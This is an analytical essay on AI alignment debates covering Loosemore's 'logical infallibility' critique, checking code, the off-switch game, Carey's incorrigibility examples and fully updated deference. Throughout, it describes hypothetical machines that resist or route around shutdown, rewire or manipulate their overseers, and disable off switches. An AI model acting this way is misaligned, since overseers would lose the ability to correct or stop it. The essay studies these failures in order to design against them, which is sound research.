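In 2013, objectors suggested making a system understand language before it became superintelligent. When Bensinger wrote that a superintelligence could solve the general problem of meaning but that by then it would be rather late to start on safety, one of them answered, "Then solve semantics in a seed." Another argued that engineers would want a system that could extract meaning from language before they wanted one that could rewrite its own code, and that they would probably use the first as the core of any later machine capable of rapid self-improvement. The program told to become friendly would then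 be able to understand the instruction, and its programmers would not have to replace friendliness with a list of landmarks.

A machine can also be given the task of learning what people want. The Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, describes a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their decisions. Suppose it watches a firefighter run into a burning building and save a baby boy. She may have wanted to rescue him, to get warm or to exercise. If the machine knows nothing else about firefighters, fires and babies, it cannot tell which from one rescue. The hope is that it can work out people's goals by observing many people's decisions in many situations, since each decision reveals something about those goals.

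This is a version of Bensinger's route through preferences. When the machine in the table discovered that its designers wanted contented people, it treated this as a reason to keep counting smiles. A machine whose utility function refers to whatever people want would treat the same discovery as information about its own goal, and would start working to make people contented. Step 3 is true of such a machine, provided that its designers have correctly specified whose wants count and that it does not gain by changing those wants. Bensinger would not disagree, since he says that a machine with stable preferences built this way would clearly be friendly.

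Proponents also have an answer to the reversed order. A system that receives an instruction must already have some way of choosing what to do. If it is pursuing a goal, the instruction is one more fact about its surroundings, and it will comply when complying serves that goal. If it has no goal yet, its designers still have to build the part that turns an instruction it understands into action. Legg hoped engineers could do this by finding the machine's model of happiness and using it as the goal. This is easier than the original problem, because designers who can draw on a good model of what they mean no longer have to write the goal from scratch.

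The designers would also have to make the connection in time, after the system understands enough and before it can resist changes to its goal. Some proponents expect the system to reach a full understanding of human values only after it can resist. People's values change as they reflect, and even a very clever person cannot say what they would end up valuing. An objector can reply that ruling out the drip takes much less than a full understanding, and that designers could start with a system that gets the obvious cases right.

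A commenter on Bensinger's essay suggested that people could use a system that cared only approximately about their intentions to help work out how to control its successors, as long as it did not improve itself too fast for them to keep up. Bensinger's own argument is a reason for doubt, since he thinks that a half-good machine editing its own morality is at least as likely to end up 40% good as 60% good, whereas a clumsy programmer of AI can get steadily better at programming AI. But he is describing a machine that edits itself, and in the commenter's proposal, people who can recognize a bad result would still decide which edits to keep.

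## The charge that AI risk arguments assume an infallible goal code

Bensinger's machine knows that its goal is not what its designers wanted, and it pursues the goal anyway. Loosemore thinks no intelligent machine could do this without contradicting itself. In the *Maverick Nanny* paper, he argues that the catastrophe scenarios rest on a hidden assumption about how machines treat their own conclusions. He calls it the doctrine of logical infallibility.

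### What the doctrine says

The simplest logical reasoning program starts with axioms, which it takes to be true, and adds a new statement only when it can prove it from the statements it already has. Loosemore says this is too limited for a real AI, so engineers replace "true" and "false" with probabilities or degrees of truth, add makeshift fixes that logicians haven't approved, and let the program withdraw statements. But he thinks people who speculate about future AI often still assume that, as in the simple program, a conclusion is final once the program has reached it.

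The doctrine differs from overconfidence because a machine that follows it can reach uncertain conclusions and even attach a number to the uncertainty. But when evidence suggests that a conclusion is unsound, the machine cannot consider that its own reasoning went wrong. Loosemore attributes the doctrine to people who favour what he calls Canonical Logical AI, designs that reason over explicit propositions and maximize an explicit utility function. He also says that if the machine's engineers protest that its reasoning was faulty and it refuses to change its conclusion, these people treat the refusal as correct, or at least as consistent with intelligence.

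The longer version that IEET published contrasts this with ordinary engineering, where developers routinely add sanity checks to catch obviously absurd results. Loosemore complains that in the scenarios, the machine irrevocably commits itself to stuffing people into jars as soon as one number passes a threshold.

### Five facts and a contradiction

Loosemore lists five facts that any such machine would know about itself:

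- Many of its more abstract concepts have unclear boundaries. If it reaches a conclusion about an "infelicity", for example, it may not be able to point to something and be sure that it is one.
- New information can overturn what it knows.
- The probabilities it reasons with can contain many kinds of unavoidable error.
- Its builders may keep revising its reasoning methods, and an update may change its conclusions in unexpected ways, especially when the reasoning is long or very abstract.
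- Limited resources force it to cut its searches short, and its conclusions can depend on exactly where it stopped.

Only a machine with infinite resources and access to every possible universe could escape these limits, and Loosemore dismisses such a machine as fantasy. A real superintelligence would therefore know that it would sometimes be wrong. If its design also made it treat its conclusions as beyond question, it would believe both "I know I am fallible" and "I must behave as if I am infallible", as Loosemore put it in 2015. He finds it unbelievable that any coherent system could tolerate this contradiction, let alone one too intelligent for people to stop.

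Proponents of AI risk arguments often tell critics that they are anthropomorphizing by expecting a machine to think as people do or to share their morals. Loosemore replies that his argument does not depend on human values, and that he is only holding the machine to ordinary standards of logical consistency. He says beginning students of AI learn that a massive contradiction in a logical system will spread through all of the system's knowledge and make it fail. In classical logic, a program that accepted a contradiction could prove any statement.

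Loosemore's 2014 paper is not entirely consistent about what would happen to the machine. At one point, the machine wakes up on its first day, declares itself logically bankrupt and blows a fuse. In the conclusion, it repairs itself instead. It looks for a new design that takes account of as much context as possible, and becomes a constraint-relaxation system, which settles on an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once. It also puts its checking code, which compares its plans with what its designers say they intended, in the most secure place it can.

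In the IEET version, people play a larger part in the repair. Engineers who came close to building such a machine would have it help with its own redesign, long before it had access to any dopamine. The machine would point out the contradiction and recommend the change because it expected to become more unstable otherwise. Loosemore thinks the new design should also make it more intelligent.

A commenter on the 2015 version noticed a gap in this prediction. Loosemore had written that the machine would look for the "best way" to remove the contradiction, but a way can only be best for some purpose. A machine with a fixed goal would judge possible redesigns by that goal. The commenter therefore expected it to adopt a new way of reasoning but still rearrange the universe to satisfy its original goal. Following all of Loosemore's advice about context and flexibility could then make the machine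 more effective at putting people on drips.

### The evidence that proponents hold the doctrine

Loosemore coined the phrase "doctrine of logical infallibility", so he had to show that proponents had expressed the idea in their writing. He began by imagining a conversation in which the programmers tell the machine that its reasoning can go wrong. They give a design error that makes it act against their intentions as a perfect example, and say this is why they are challenging it over the dopamine drip plan. According to Loosemore, the scenarios make sense only if the machine replies, "I don't care."

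In the version on the IEET site, the machine's reply is longer and adds that the doctrine guarantees that whatever the machine has concluded is correct. This change matters because a machine that says only that it doesn't care may agree with everything the programmers have told it, which is how Bensinger describes the situation. Loosemore himself added the machine's belief in its own accuracy.

He also quoted Muehlhauser and Helm, whose 2012 chapter on machine ethics describes an imaginary being called the Golem Genie. It is a "precise, instruction-following genie", and they compare it to the kind of superintelligence that an intelligence explosion could produce. They expect two of its properties to cause trouble:

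- **Superpower.** The genie has unprecedented power to reshape reality, so it achieves its goals by efficient methods that people would not expect. To maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with trillions of digital minds that all run the same pleasant experience in a loop.
- **Literalness.** The genie "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". It therefore violates what people think of as common sense and fails to respect the subtlety of human values.

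Loosemore wrote in his symposium paper that literalness "looks like" a clear statement of the doctrine, and in the longer versions that it is one. He accused Muehlhauser and Helm of sleight of hand for describing the genie as inconsistent only with human expectations. In his view, the inconsistency is within the genie itself, which is powerful enough to know that its reasoning is fallible.

The quotation does not support him well. Literalness, as Muehlhauser and Helm describe it, limits the kinds of instructions the genie can take but does not affect how sure the genie is of its conclusions. The genie could recognize only precise rules and still doubt every prediction it made about how to satisfy them.

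His other target was the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that, without special precautions, goal-driven systems would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. Loosemore thought only a machine bound by the doctrine could be so single-minded. He reported in the LessWrong comments that Omohundro had readily agreed at the symposium that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing. This is only Loosemore's account, and Omohundro may have been agreeing to something weaker, such as that these systems do not revise their final goals.

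### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

Several people replied on LessWrong in 2015 that proponents held no such doctrine. One commenter agreed with Loosemore that the doctrine was completely crazy, but denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed it. On this commenter's reading of Yudkowsky, the machine listens to the protests, understands them and updates its beliefs. It learns, for instance, that people are very unhappy in the last few seconds before it makes them extremely happy forever. These new beliefs have little effect on what it does, because its choice depends on its goal and the beliefs relevant to it.

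Another commenter argued that Loosemore had confused infallibility about facts with infallibility about values. A practical system must handle uncertainty about the world, and even about mathematics, but it can still be completely certain about its "supergoal", the goal that its other goals serve.

The commenter also explained why the supergoal is special. A machine can revise a lesser goal when it learns that the goal does not serve a higher one. For example, a machine whose goal is to reach a town gives up the goal of driving down a particular road when it learns that the road is closed. To revise its highest goal, it would need a reason that refers to an even higher goal. So either some goal remains fixed, or the machine needs a standard for choosing goals that is not itself a goal, and the commenter knew of no such standard.

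Someone else proposed the name "goal infallibility" and gave two examples. In the first, the machine's goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a state recorded in some training data. People can persuade this machine that it has measured the chemistry badly, or that another drug would work better. They can't persuade it by appealing to true happiness or human rights, because its goal refers only to brain chemistry. The second machine's goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy. Its programmers can change its behaviour by convincing it that it misunderstood them, so it is open to more correction than the first machine. But its deference to them is fixed, and nobody can convince it to listen to the whole of humanity instead.

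One commenter imagined a machine built to maximize B001, a definition of benevolence that differs from what its programmers mean by the word. The commenter asked why the machine would modify itself to maximize what the programmers meant.

Another commenter compared the goal to faulty arithmetic. If engineers hard-code a buggy arithmetic routine into a machine, instead of letting it learn about whole numbers from data, the machine gets some sums wrong and never detects the errors, because it uses the same routine to check its calculations. The commenter advised against hard-coding anything important without proving it correct.

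This analogy explains how a capable machine can have a fault that the rest of its intelligence does not repair, but it is less exact in other ways. A machine that adds wrongly may build bridges that fall down, and would then learn that something was wrong by its own standards. It also doesn't know what its fault is, whereas the machine with the drip knows exactly how its goal differs from what its designers intended.

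Both sides also used the word "error" without saying whose standard they had in mind. Loosemore calls the drip plan the clear result of a programming error. A commenter replied that nobody had programmed the machine to do good, and that "there are no errors in its code". The programmers did make an error, since the code does not do what they wanted. But the machine would find no error if it compared its plan with its utility function.

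### The drip in numbers

An example with invented figures compares a machine that has a fixed goal with one that is uncertain about its goal. Suppose a fixed utility function scores a world where everyone is on the drip at 100, ordinary life at 60 and a failed attempt at the drip at 0. The machine assigns a probability of 90% to the drip working and 99% to its designers objecting.

The expected utility of the drip is 0.9 × 100 = 90, which is higher than the 60 for ordinary life. As with the jars, the calculation does not include the machine's belief about its designers.

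Now suppose the machine is uncertain about the goal itself. It treats the function in its code as a possibly faulty record of the goal its designers intended. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to their having intended a goal that scores any attempt at the drip at −100, whether or not the attempt works, and 0.01 to their having intended the function in its code. For simplicity, both goals score ordinary life at 60.

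| Machine | Drip | Ordinary life | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 60 | Drip |
| Uncertain goal | 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × 90 = −98.1 | 60 | Ordinary life |

Both machines know the same facts about people, but only the machine with the uncertain goal uses what it knows about its designers. It would not need to be very sure that they object. If *p* is the probability that the intended goal rules out the drip, the drip scores 90 − 190*p*, which falls below 60 once *p* exceeds about 0.16. Some researchers have since proposed building this kind of uncertainty into systems, but someone has to choose to do so.

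Loosemore's five facts give the machine with the fixed goal reasons to doubt the figure of 0.9. If it decides that its probabilities are unreliable or that it stopped searching too soon, it may lower its estimate of the chance of success. Below 0.6, the drip scores less than ordinary life and the machine leaves people alone. So Loosemore is right that a machine aware of its own fallibility would be more careful. But it would be careful only about whether the drip works, and the score of 100 would stay the same. It could test the drug, build spare pumps and go ahead once the chance of success was high enough.

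Ordinary software already behaves like the machine with the fixed goal. A commenter with experience of numerical optimization gave the example of George Dantzig, a pioneer of the field, who used a computer to work out a weight-loss diet and got one that called for 500 gallons of vinegar. The answer satisfied the program's formula but was useless to a dieter, and producing it didn't require the program to believe itself infallible. The commenter noted that people could see the answer was absurd before acting on it, and was more worried about programs that act faster than anyone can check them. Loosemore could also cite the story, since it shows why sensible engineers add sanity checks.

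### Loosemore's rejoinder

Loosemore did not think these replies answered him. When a commenter told him that MIRI's argument was about goals, and that the genie knows but doesn't care, he replied that this only repeated the incoherent statements he had written his paper to examine. He gave much the same answer to the comment about B001, calling it a recital of the "standard line" by someone writing as if his paper did not exist.

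In another comment, he divided the doctrine into five parts:

1. The machine decides to force people onto the drip.
2. It knows that there is massive evidence that the plan conflicts with the goal of human happiness. People scream, beg it to stop and patiently explain that there is more to happiness than dopamine.
3. A conflict on this scale would normally be a sign that the planning mechanism had failed. Loosemore says that every programmer he knows who works on real AI systems agrees, and would want the machine to stop everything and turn itself in for debugging.
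4. The machine knows that its planning mechanism can fail in this way.
5. It carries out the plan anyway.

Loosemore wrote that any machine that does all this follows the doctrine by definition. He added that he did not know why a machine would behave this way, since the proposal was not his.

Proponents do predict roughly this behaviour, so the charge is nearly true on this definition, but the definition has changed from the one in the paper. In the paper, a machine under the doctrine cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, whereas the machine in the comment knows that it may have. One commenter distinguished doing something dumb because you think it is correct from realizing that it is dumb and being compelled to do it anyway. The commenter said that "infallibility" fits only the first case and that "inevitability" would be a better name for the second. Loosemore answered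 that he had always meant something close to the second case, and that he saw no substantial difference between his two descriptions.

Loosemore's argument depends, though, on the difference between a machine that believes its conclusions are always correct and one that acts on a fixed utility function. The first would contradict the five facts, but the second can accept them and have no false belief about itself. Loosemore answers that the belief is implicit, because a machine that always acts on its planning engine's output acts as though it believed the engine was always right. People do often infer beliefs from behaviour, but the same behaviour can have other explanations. For example, a referee may see on a replay that she made the wrong decision but let it stand because the rules do not allow her to change it.

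Loosemore also told a story about a gardening machine whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planning engine concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The machine knows that this will turn the strawberries into smears of charcoal, and it hears the people in the kitchen protesting. He thinks it would be ludicrous to say that a superintelligence would go ahead.

The gardening machine fails by its own standard. Its utility function rewards picked strawberries, so it would give the flamethrower a very low score, because the machine expects the result to be charcoal. The drip is different because the machine expects it to produce a great deal of what its function rewards. The gardening story would match only if the function rewarded something like clearing the strawberry bed as fast as possible, in which case the flamethrower might be a good choice.

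A commenter suspected that Loosemore was giving the machine knowledge that its code would not contain. If the programmers named the function it maximizes "programmersSatisfied", Loosemore seems to expect that the machine would read the name, notice that maximizing the function will not satisfy the programmers, and conclude that something is wrong. The commenter thought the machine would more likely ignore the name, or even accept the function as a helpful definition of what satisfies the programmers.

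Loosemore also replied that the distinction between final goals and lesser goals is artificial. Since everyone agreed that a machine would revise a lesser goal that led to absurd results, he suggested that programmers could make friendliness a lesser goal. When a commenter asked what the final goal would then be, he described a long, vague and generous statement that would summarize what friendliness involves and tell the machine not to go to extremes. The commenter said this was close to telling the machine to "do it right". Loosemore himself preferred to give up the final goal's special status and rely on a very large number of constraints.

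### What is left of the charge

Loosemore then conceded that certain kinds of planning mechanism would produce the behaviour that proponents describe. He was not worried, because he still expected such a machine to behave too absurdly during development to become dangerous, which is his argument for step 4. That may be true, but it does not support the claim in his paper's abstract that the scenarios are logically incoherent.

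Loosemore's charge has more force against a machine whose goal is stated in the same concepts it uses to understand the world. His description of Canonical Logical AI includes this feature, since its goals are statements of the same form as its beliefs. Suppose the goal is "maximize human happiness" and the machine has a single concept of happiness. By the first of the five facts, it knows that the concept's boundaries are unclear, and people's protests are evidence about where they lie. Once it learns that the drip is not happiness, it also learns that the drip does not serve its goal. A proponent who still predicts that this machine would use the drip has left out a step in the argument.

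The evidence would not be unanimous. One commenter knew people who thought direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres was the right way to live and would choose it for themselves. But that would be their own choice, and a machine that took everyone's views into account would learn that most people refuse it.

Proponents can fill in the missing step by keeping the machine's goal separate from its concept of happiness, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smile classifier. This design is coherent, but it does not follow from superintelligence. Proponents are assuming that people would build the machine this way, and they still have to explain why competent engineers would. Loosemore was right that the scenarios need a part of the machine that evidence cannot correct, though he was wrong to call that part a belief.

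## Building the correction in

Competent engineers would not want a machine with a goal that no evidence could correct. An obvious precaution is to have the machine compare its plans with what its designers intended and stop when the two differ. Yudkowsky considered this in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, a 2011 conference paper. Loosemore quoted the relevant passages at length and attacked them in his article on the IEET site.

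### No ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky had noticed that even competent programmers tend to imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" when they talk about human-level AI. They picture an agent that already exists and receives its own code as a set of instructions to review. If it dislikes the likely results, it gets around the code, and if the programmer made a mistake, it works out what the programmer intended. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was picturing something like this when he said that no superintelligence would be stupid enough to fill the galaxy with smiley faces.

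In one story, a beginner made the same mistake in ordinary programming. He wrote a program that tried to print the cost of some apples and carrots before calculating it. When someone pointed out that a program can't print results it hasn't computed yet, he answered that the right solution was logical and the computer should put the instructions in the right order. But nothing in the computer represents what he was trying to do. Somebody could write a tool that reorders instructions, but that tool would be another program and could have its own mistakes.

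Yudkowsky says much the same about checking. According to Loosemore, he concedes that having a machine check its code against its programmers' wishes would be "an extremely good idea". Programmers jokingly call the instruction they would like to give "Do What I Mean", and Yudkowsky warns that somebody has to write this instruction too. Suppose the programmers write it as a preference for maximizing their satisfaction with the code. The machine might satisfy that preference better by rewiring their brains than by any change to the code. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky called Do What I Mean a "major, nontrivial technical challenge".

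He had already written a story about a correction device that fails. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man in a wheelchair owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes whatever outcome he specifies more likely. His mother is trapped in a burning building, so he specifies that she should get as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and it assigns a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses that button. But it assigns no penalty to a future in which he regrets the wish and can't press the button, and a burning beam crushes him as he reaches for it.

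### Loosemore's checking code

Loosemore agreed that there was no ghost but said the AI didn't need one, because his checking code would be another part of the program. That code would intervene at the slightest sign that a plan conflicted with the programmers' wishes.

He then retold Yudkowsky's scenario from the machine's point of view. The machine plans to put a smiley face into every molecule, and the checking code makes it ask the programmers first. They say no. The machine then decides to abduct them and rewire their brains so that they say yes. Loosemore asked how it could do this, since the checking code would make it ask the programmers about that plan too, and they would refuse.

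Loosemore argued that Yudkowsky had let the machine skip the check because skipping it was more efficient, and he called this sleight of hand. In the story, the machine is allowed to override its checking code for the sake of efficiency, but not to override its goal when its programmers tell it the goal is wrong. Loosemore thought designers could easily put efficiency far down the machine's list of priorities, and that the scenario would then no longer work.

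The passage he quotes doesn't mention efficiency, though. The machine in Yudkowsky's example chooses rewiring because it gets a higher score. If an honest change to the code would bring the programmers' satisfaction to 90 out of 100 and rewiring would bring it to 100, a machine that maximizes satisfaction chooses rewiring even if it takes much more work.

Loosemore has in mind a different design, in which the programmers must approve every plan before the machine carries it out, however high the plan scores. The machine would have to propose the rewiring to people who had not yet been rewired, so Yudkowsky's example doesn't work against this design. Loosemore is right that designers could choose it and that nothing about intelligence rules it out.

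The correction is harder to build than he suggests, because asking the programmers is itself an action. The machine must decide what to tell them, how much detail to include and which consequences to mention. If it is still maximizing its score, it will treat their approval as another obstacle to plan around. It could describe the dopamine drip as a free treatment that would end depression everywhere. That might be true, and the programmers might well agree to it.

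### What the check has to recognize

When Loosemore took his argument to LessWrong in 2015, a commenter raised a problem of this kind. The commenter said the checking code would work if there were a way of explaining plans that led programmers to approve only the ones that weren't terrible, but thought that finding one was most of the problem. The machine's concepts may differ from people's, in which case it would have to learn human concepts and translate its plans into them before anyone could judge the plans.

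Loosemore replied that the machine could start with a quick test of how forceful a plan was, by checking whether it gave people choices or made them do something against their will. If the plan was forceful, the machine would take more care and ask a sample of people how they felt about it.

The commenter thought this moved the difficulty into the word "forceful". A machine can manipulate people with text alone, so the test would have to count psychological manipulation as force. A very advanced machine might have a concept that matched what people mean by force, but the designers would have to find it. Other concepts might match it on every example the designers tried but differ in some important case. The smile classifier had the same problem, but here it affects the part of the machine that was supposed to catch such errors.

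Loosemore said that the commenter had found exactly where they disagreed. In the kind of system he favoured, a concept is a cluster of many weak constraints. The system would link manipulation to intentional deception, deception to harm, and harm to unfriendliness, so nobody would need to remember manipulation as a special case. That is a reasonable account of how people recognize a kind of manipulation they have never met. But he had not published the design in enough detail for anyone to test it, and he said he was keeping much of it private because the same mechanisms would make an AI very powerful.

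His answer also relies heavily on the idea of deception. But a machine could manipulate people by telling them only true things, chosen for their effect. A rich enough concept of manipulation would cover this too, but the designers would still have to make sure the checking code used that concept.

### The off-switch game

Checking code restrains a machine that might otherwise do something its designers don't want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues looked for a design in which the machine has its own reason to accept correction.

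Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to the human, where *U* is positive if the action is good for her and negative if it is bad. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human, but it doesn't know *U*. It moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** The robot goes ahead without giving the human a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch. The result is worth *U*.
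- **Switch off.** The robot shuts itself down. The result is worth 0.
- **Defer.** The robot tells the human what it plans to do and waits. The result is worth *U* if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

If the human always chooses well, allowing the action when *U* is positive and stopping it when *U* is negative, then deferring is worth the larger of *U* and 0, so its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* or 0, its average can't be smaller than the average of either. Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

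For example, suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that *U* is +10 and a 10% chance that it is −40.

| Choice | If *U* is +10 | If *U* is −40 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −40 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Deferring beats acting by 4, the expected harm the human prevents (0.1 × 40). The robot gains by leaving its off switch alone, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good.

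This works only because the robot treats the human's decision as information about *U*. If lightning had an even chance of switching the robot off, whatever the value of *U*, waiting would be worth half of 5, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress this difference between a human and a random failure. A robot that saw its owner as a random hazard would have no reason to keep the switch.

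The advantage also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The next table keeps the same two values of *U* and varies the robot's confidence. The last column gives the human error rate above which the robot does better by acting without her, assuming she is equally likely to stop a good action and to allow a bad one.

| Confidence that *U* is +10 | Act | Defer | Gain from deferring | Error rate that cancels the gain |
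|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.04 | 0.4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is completely certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to anyone else. Sometimes people would want a machine not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the toddler switch it off. But a machine that is certain of the wrong goal will not let its designers switch it off either. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model of human error and similarly concludes that, when people are less than fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

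Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what its owner wants can't pick out a useful action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

### Misheard answers and hidden facts

The proof assumes that the robot learns the human's true answer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Neth (2025) uses a variant of an example from Russell to examine what happens without that assumption. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Rob asks first, there is a 90% chance that she says yes, in which case the booking is worth 45 on average,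 so asking has an expected value of 40.5.

That advantage is very small. If Rob mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, in more than about 1.2% of cases, as might happen on a noisy line, it should book the hotel without asking.

Neth also argues that a machine may not always want to learn, because it can be rational in some situations to turn down free information. I. J. Good, who predicted the intelligence explosion, proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. But his theorem assumes that the person deciding maximizes expected utility and is certain to update their probabilities correctly. Exact updating takes more computation than any realistic machine could do in general, and Neth expects an advanced machine to know that its updating might go wrong, so the theorem would not apply to it.

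This complicates Loosemore's argument from fallibility. He expected that a machine would listen to the people telling it to stop if it knew its own reasoning was unreliable. Neth shows that this knowledge can sometimes be a reason not to listen, because the machine may doubt that it would draw the right lesson from what they said.

The original game also leaves out facts that only one side can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds them and finds that this gives the machine new reasons to disable its off switch. A machine can always defer to a human who is perfectly rational and knows everything relevant, but it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant itself. A superintelligence would usually be much closer to the second case. Simple attempts to restore its incentive to defer can weaken that incentive instead.

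Even a machine that hears people perfectly has to interpret what they do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that nobody can work out both what people want and how rational they are from their behaviour without assumptions about how people ought to behave. If people scream when the machine brings out the drip, it could conclude that they don't want the drip. It could also conclude that they want happiness, that the drip would provide it, and that they are panicking. The screams fit both accounts, so the designers have to build in an assumption that favours the first.

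### When the machine's model of people is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests what happens if the designers make a mistake in the part of the machine that is supposed to learn from people. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximize a human's reward while learning from her behaviour what that reward is.

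In Carey's game, the system chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The value of the risky action depends on a number that only the human knows, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have written a plus where they needed a minus, and the system doesn't know that this is possible.

| | True value if 0 | True value if 1 | Value with the sign error if 0 | Value with the sign error if 1 |
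|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 2 | −50 | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faulty system prefers the risky action in both cases. In 5% of games it has the error and the hidden value is 1, so it causes a loss of 50, or 2.5 on average over all games. The other 95% of games can gain at most 2 each, which is too little to offset this loss. The human therefore loses on average, whatever orders she gives.

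Giving her an off switch makes no difference. The faulty system understands the order to shut down, but its reward function implies that nobody who knew what she wanted would give it. The system assumes that people choose at random in fewer than 1% of cases, so it can treat the order as one of those random choices. Better knowledge of the hidden value wouldn't help either, because the system expects the risky action to do the most good in the case where it does the most harm. Carey says that a wrong prior, meaning wrong probabilities at the start, would cause the same trouble as the sign error.

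Carey then tried hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown order, which is close to what Loosemore proposed. This worked. The human orders the safe action and shuts the system down if it does anything else. She gets 1 when the system is sound and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But when Carey gave the system a route around the place where the shutdown button worked, the faulty version took it.

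Designers could try to remove the system's incentive to resist shutdown by rewarding it for shutting down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists as one requirement of a good design that the machine should neither block its off switch nor force anyone to use it. Carey shows that such a reward can easily fail one half of this requirement or the other. If the reward is large, the system shuts down even when it is working properly, and nobody gets any use out of it. If the reward exactly matches what the system would have gained by carrying on, the system leaves the button alone as long as avoiding it has some disadvantage, but not if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

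Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's beliefs about the human were sound, so Carey's examples don't contradict their theorem. But people mostly need an off switch when something has gone wrong, and Carey objects that the robot's incentive to obey it can disappear in just those cases.

### Fully updated deference

The robot in the off-switch game can learn about *U* only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI think this means the approach won't get a machine to accept shutdown. The argument appears in *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on Arbital, a reference site that hosts much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI.

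Suppose a machine believes that one of three utility functions is the right one and that people's behaviour reflects which one. It starts to pursue the first, and its programmers run for the off switch. It concludes that the first function is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. The table uses invented scores out of 100 for how well each option satisfies the correct function.

| Option | Expected score |
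|---|---|
| Pick one of the two functions and pursue it | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 |
| Compromise between them | 50 |
| Shut down and let people pursue what they want | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, then pursue it | 95 |

If the machine has only the first three options, it shuts down willingly, even though it thinks people are much worse than it is at getting what they want. If it also has the fourth, it resists. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off as soon as it can foresee that it will eventually know enough to manage without them.

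It doesn't help to make the machine believe that it can never find out which function is right. If it can learn nothing more from what people do, it has no reason to defer to them, and it will behave like a machine with a fixed goal, maximizing the average of the functions it still considers possible.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers try to shut it down, arguing that it can't be sure which colour they like. It asks them, learns that the answer is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The machine really was uncertain about what people wanted, but only about the colour of the paperclips.

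Russell objected that a machine could end up like this only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people actually want. A machine with a sensible prior would start with a wide range of possibilities and gradually narrow them down, while acting cautiously and asking permission. He added that "keep observing" is also an action. Unless the machine is certain that observing is harmless, the off-switch argument applies to that too, and the machine should let people forbid it.

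Yudkowsky answered that the machine can stop listening before it is certain. It only has to expect that further evidence won't be worth collecting, and it then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thinks that for any learning rule anyone currently knows how to write down, this average would be so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

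Russell thought a small error would do little harm. If the machine's final idea of what people want gave them 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still do far better than they could by themselves. He also rejected the complaint that learning preferences merely moves the problem up a level. He compared the problem to finding square roots, where writing down a method is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that if the rule has a mistake in it, the machine won't let anyone fix it.

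According to Astral Codex Ten, the two men disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct. A defender of Russell's approach on LessWrong similarly argued that if the true human preferences are among the possibilities the machine considers, and it refuses to shut down because it can satisfy them better by continuing, it may well be right. The refusal is a disaster when the machine has ruled out the truth from the start, as in Carey's games. That defence helps locate the problem, but it doesn't give people an off switch that works when the prior is wrong.

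In the case of the dopamine drip, the argument supports the objectors more than Yudkowsky's conclusion suggests. A researcher in the LessWrong discussion accepted fully updated deference as a good argument in general, but thought that realistic uncertainty about human wishes was very unlikely to lead a machine to murder everyone, because people so obviously don't want that. It is nearly as obvious that they don't want the drip. A machine that was really trying to learn what people want would discover this long before it settled the harder questions, and it would not plan to put anyone on a drip even if it later refused to be switched off.

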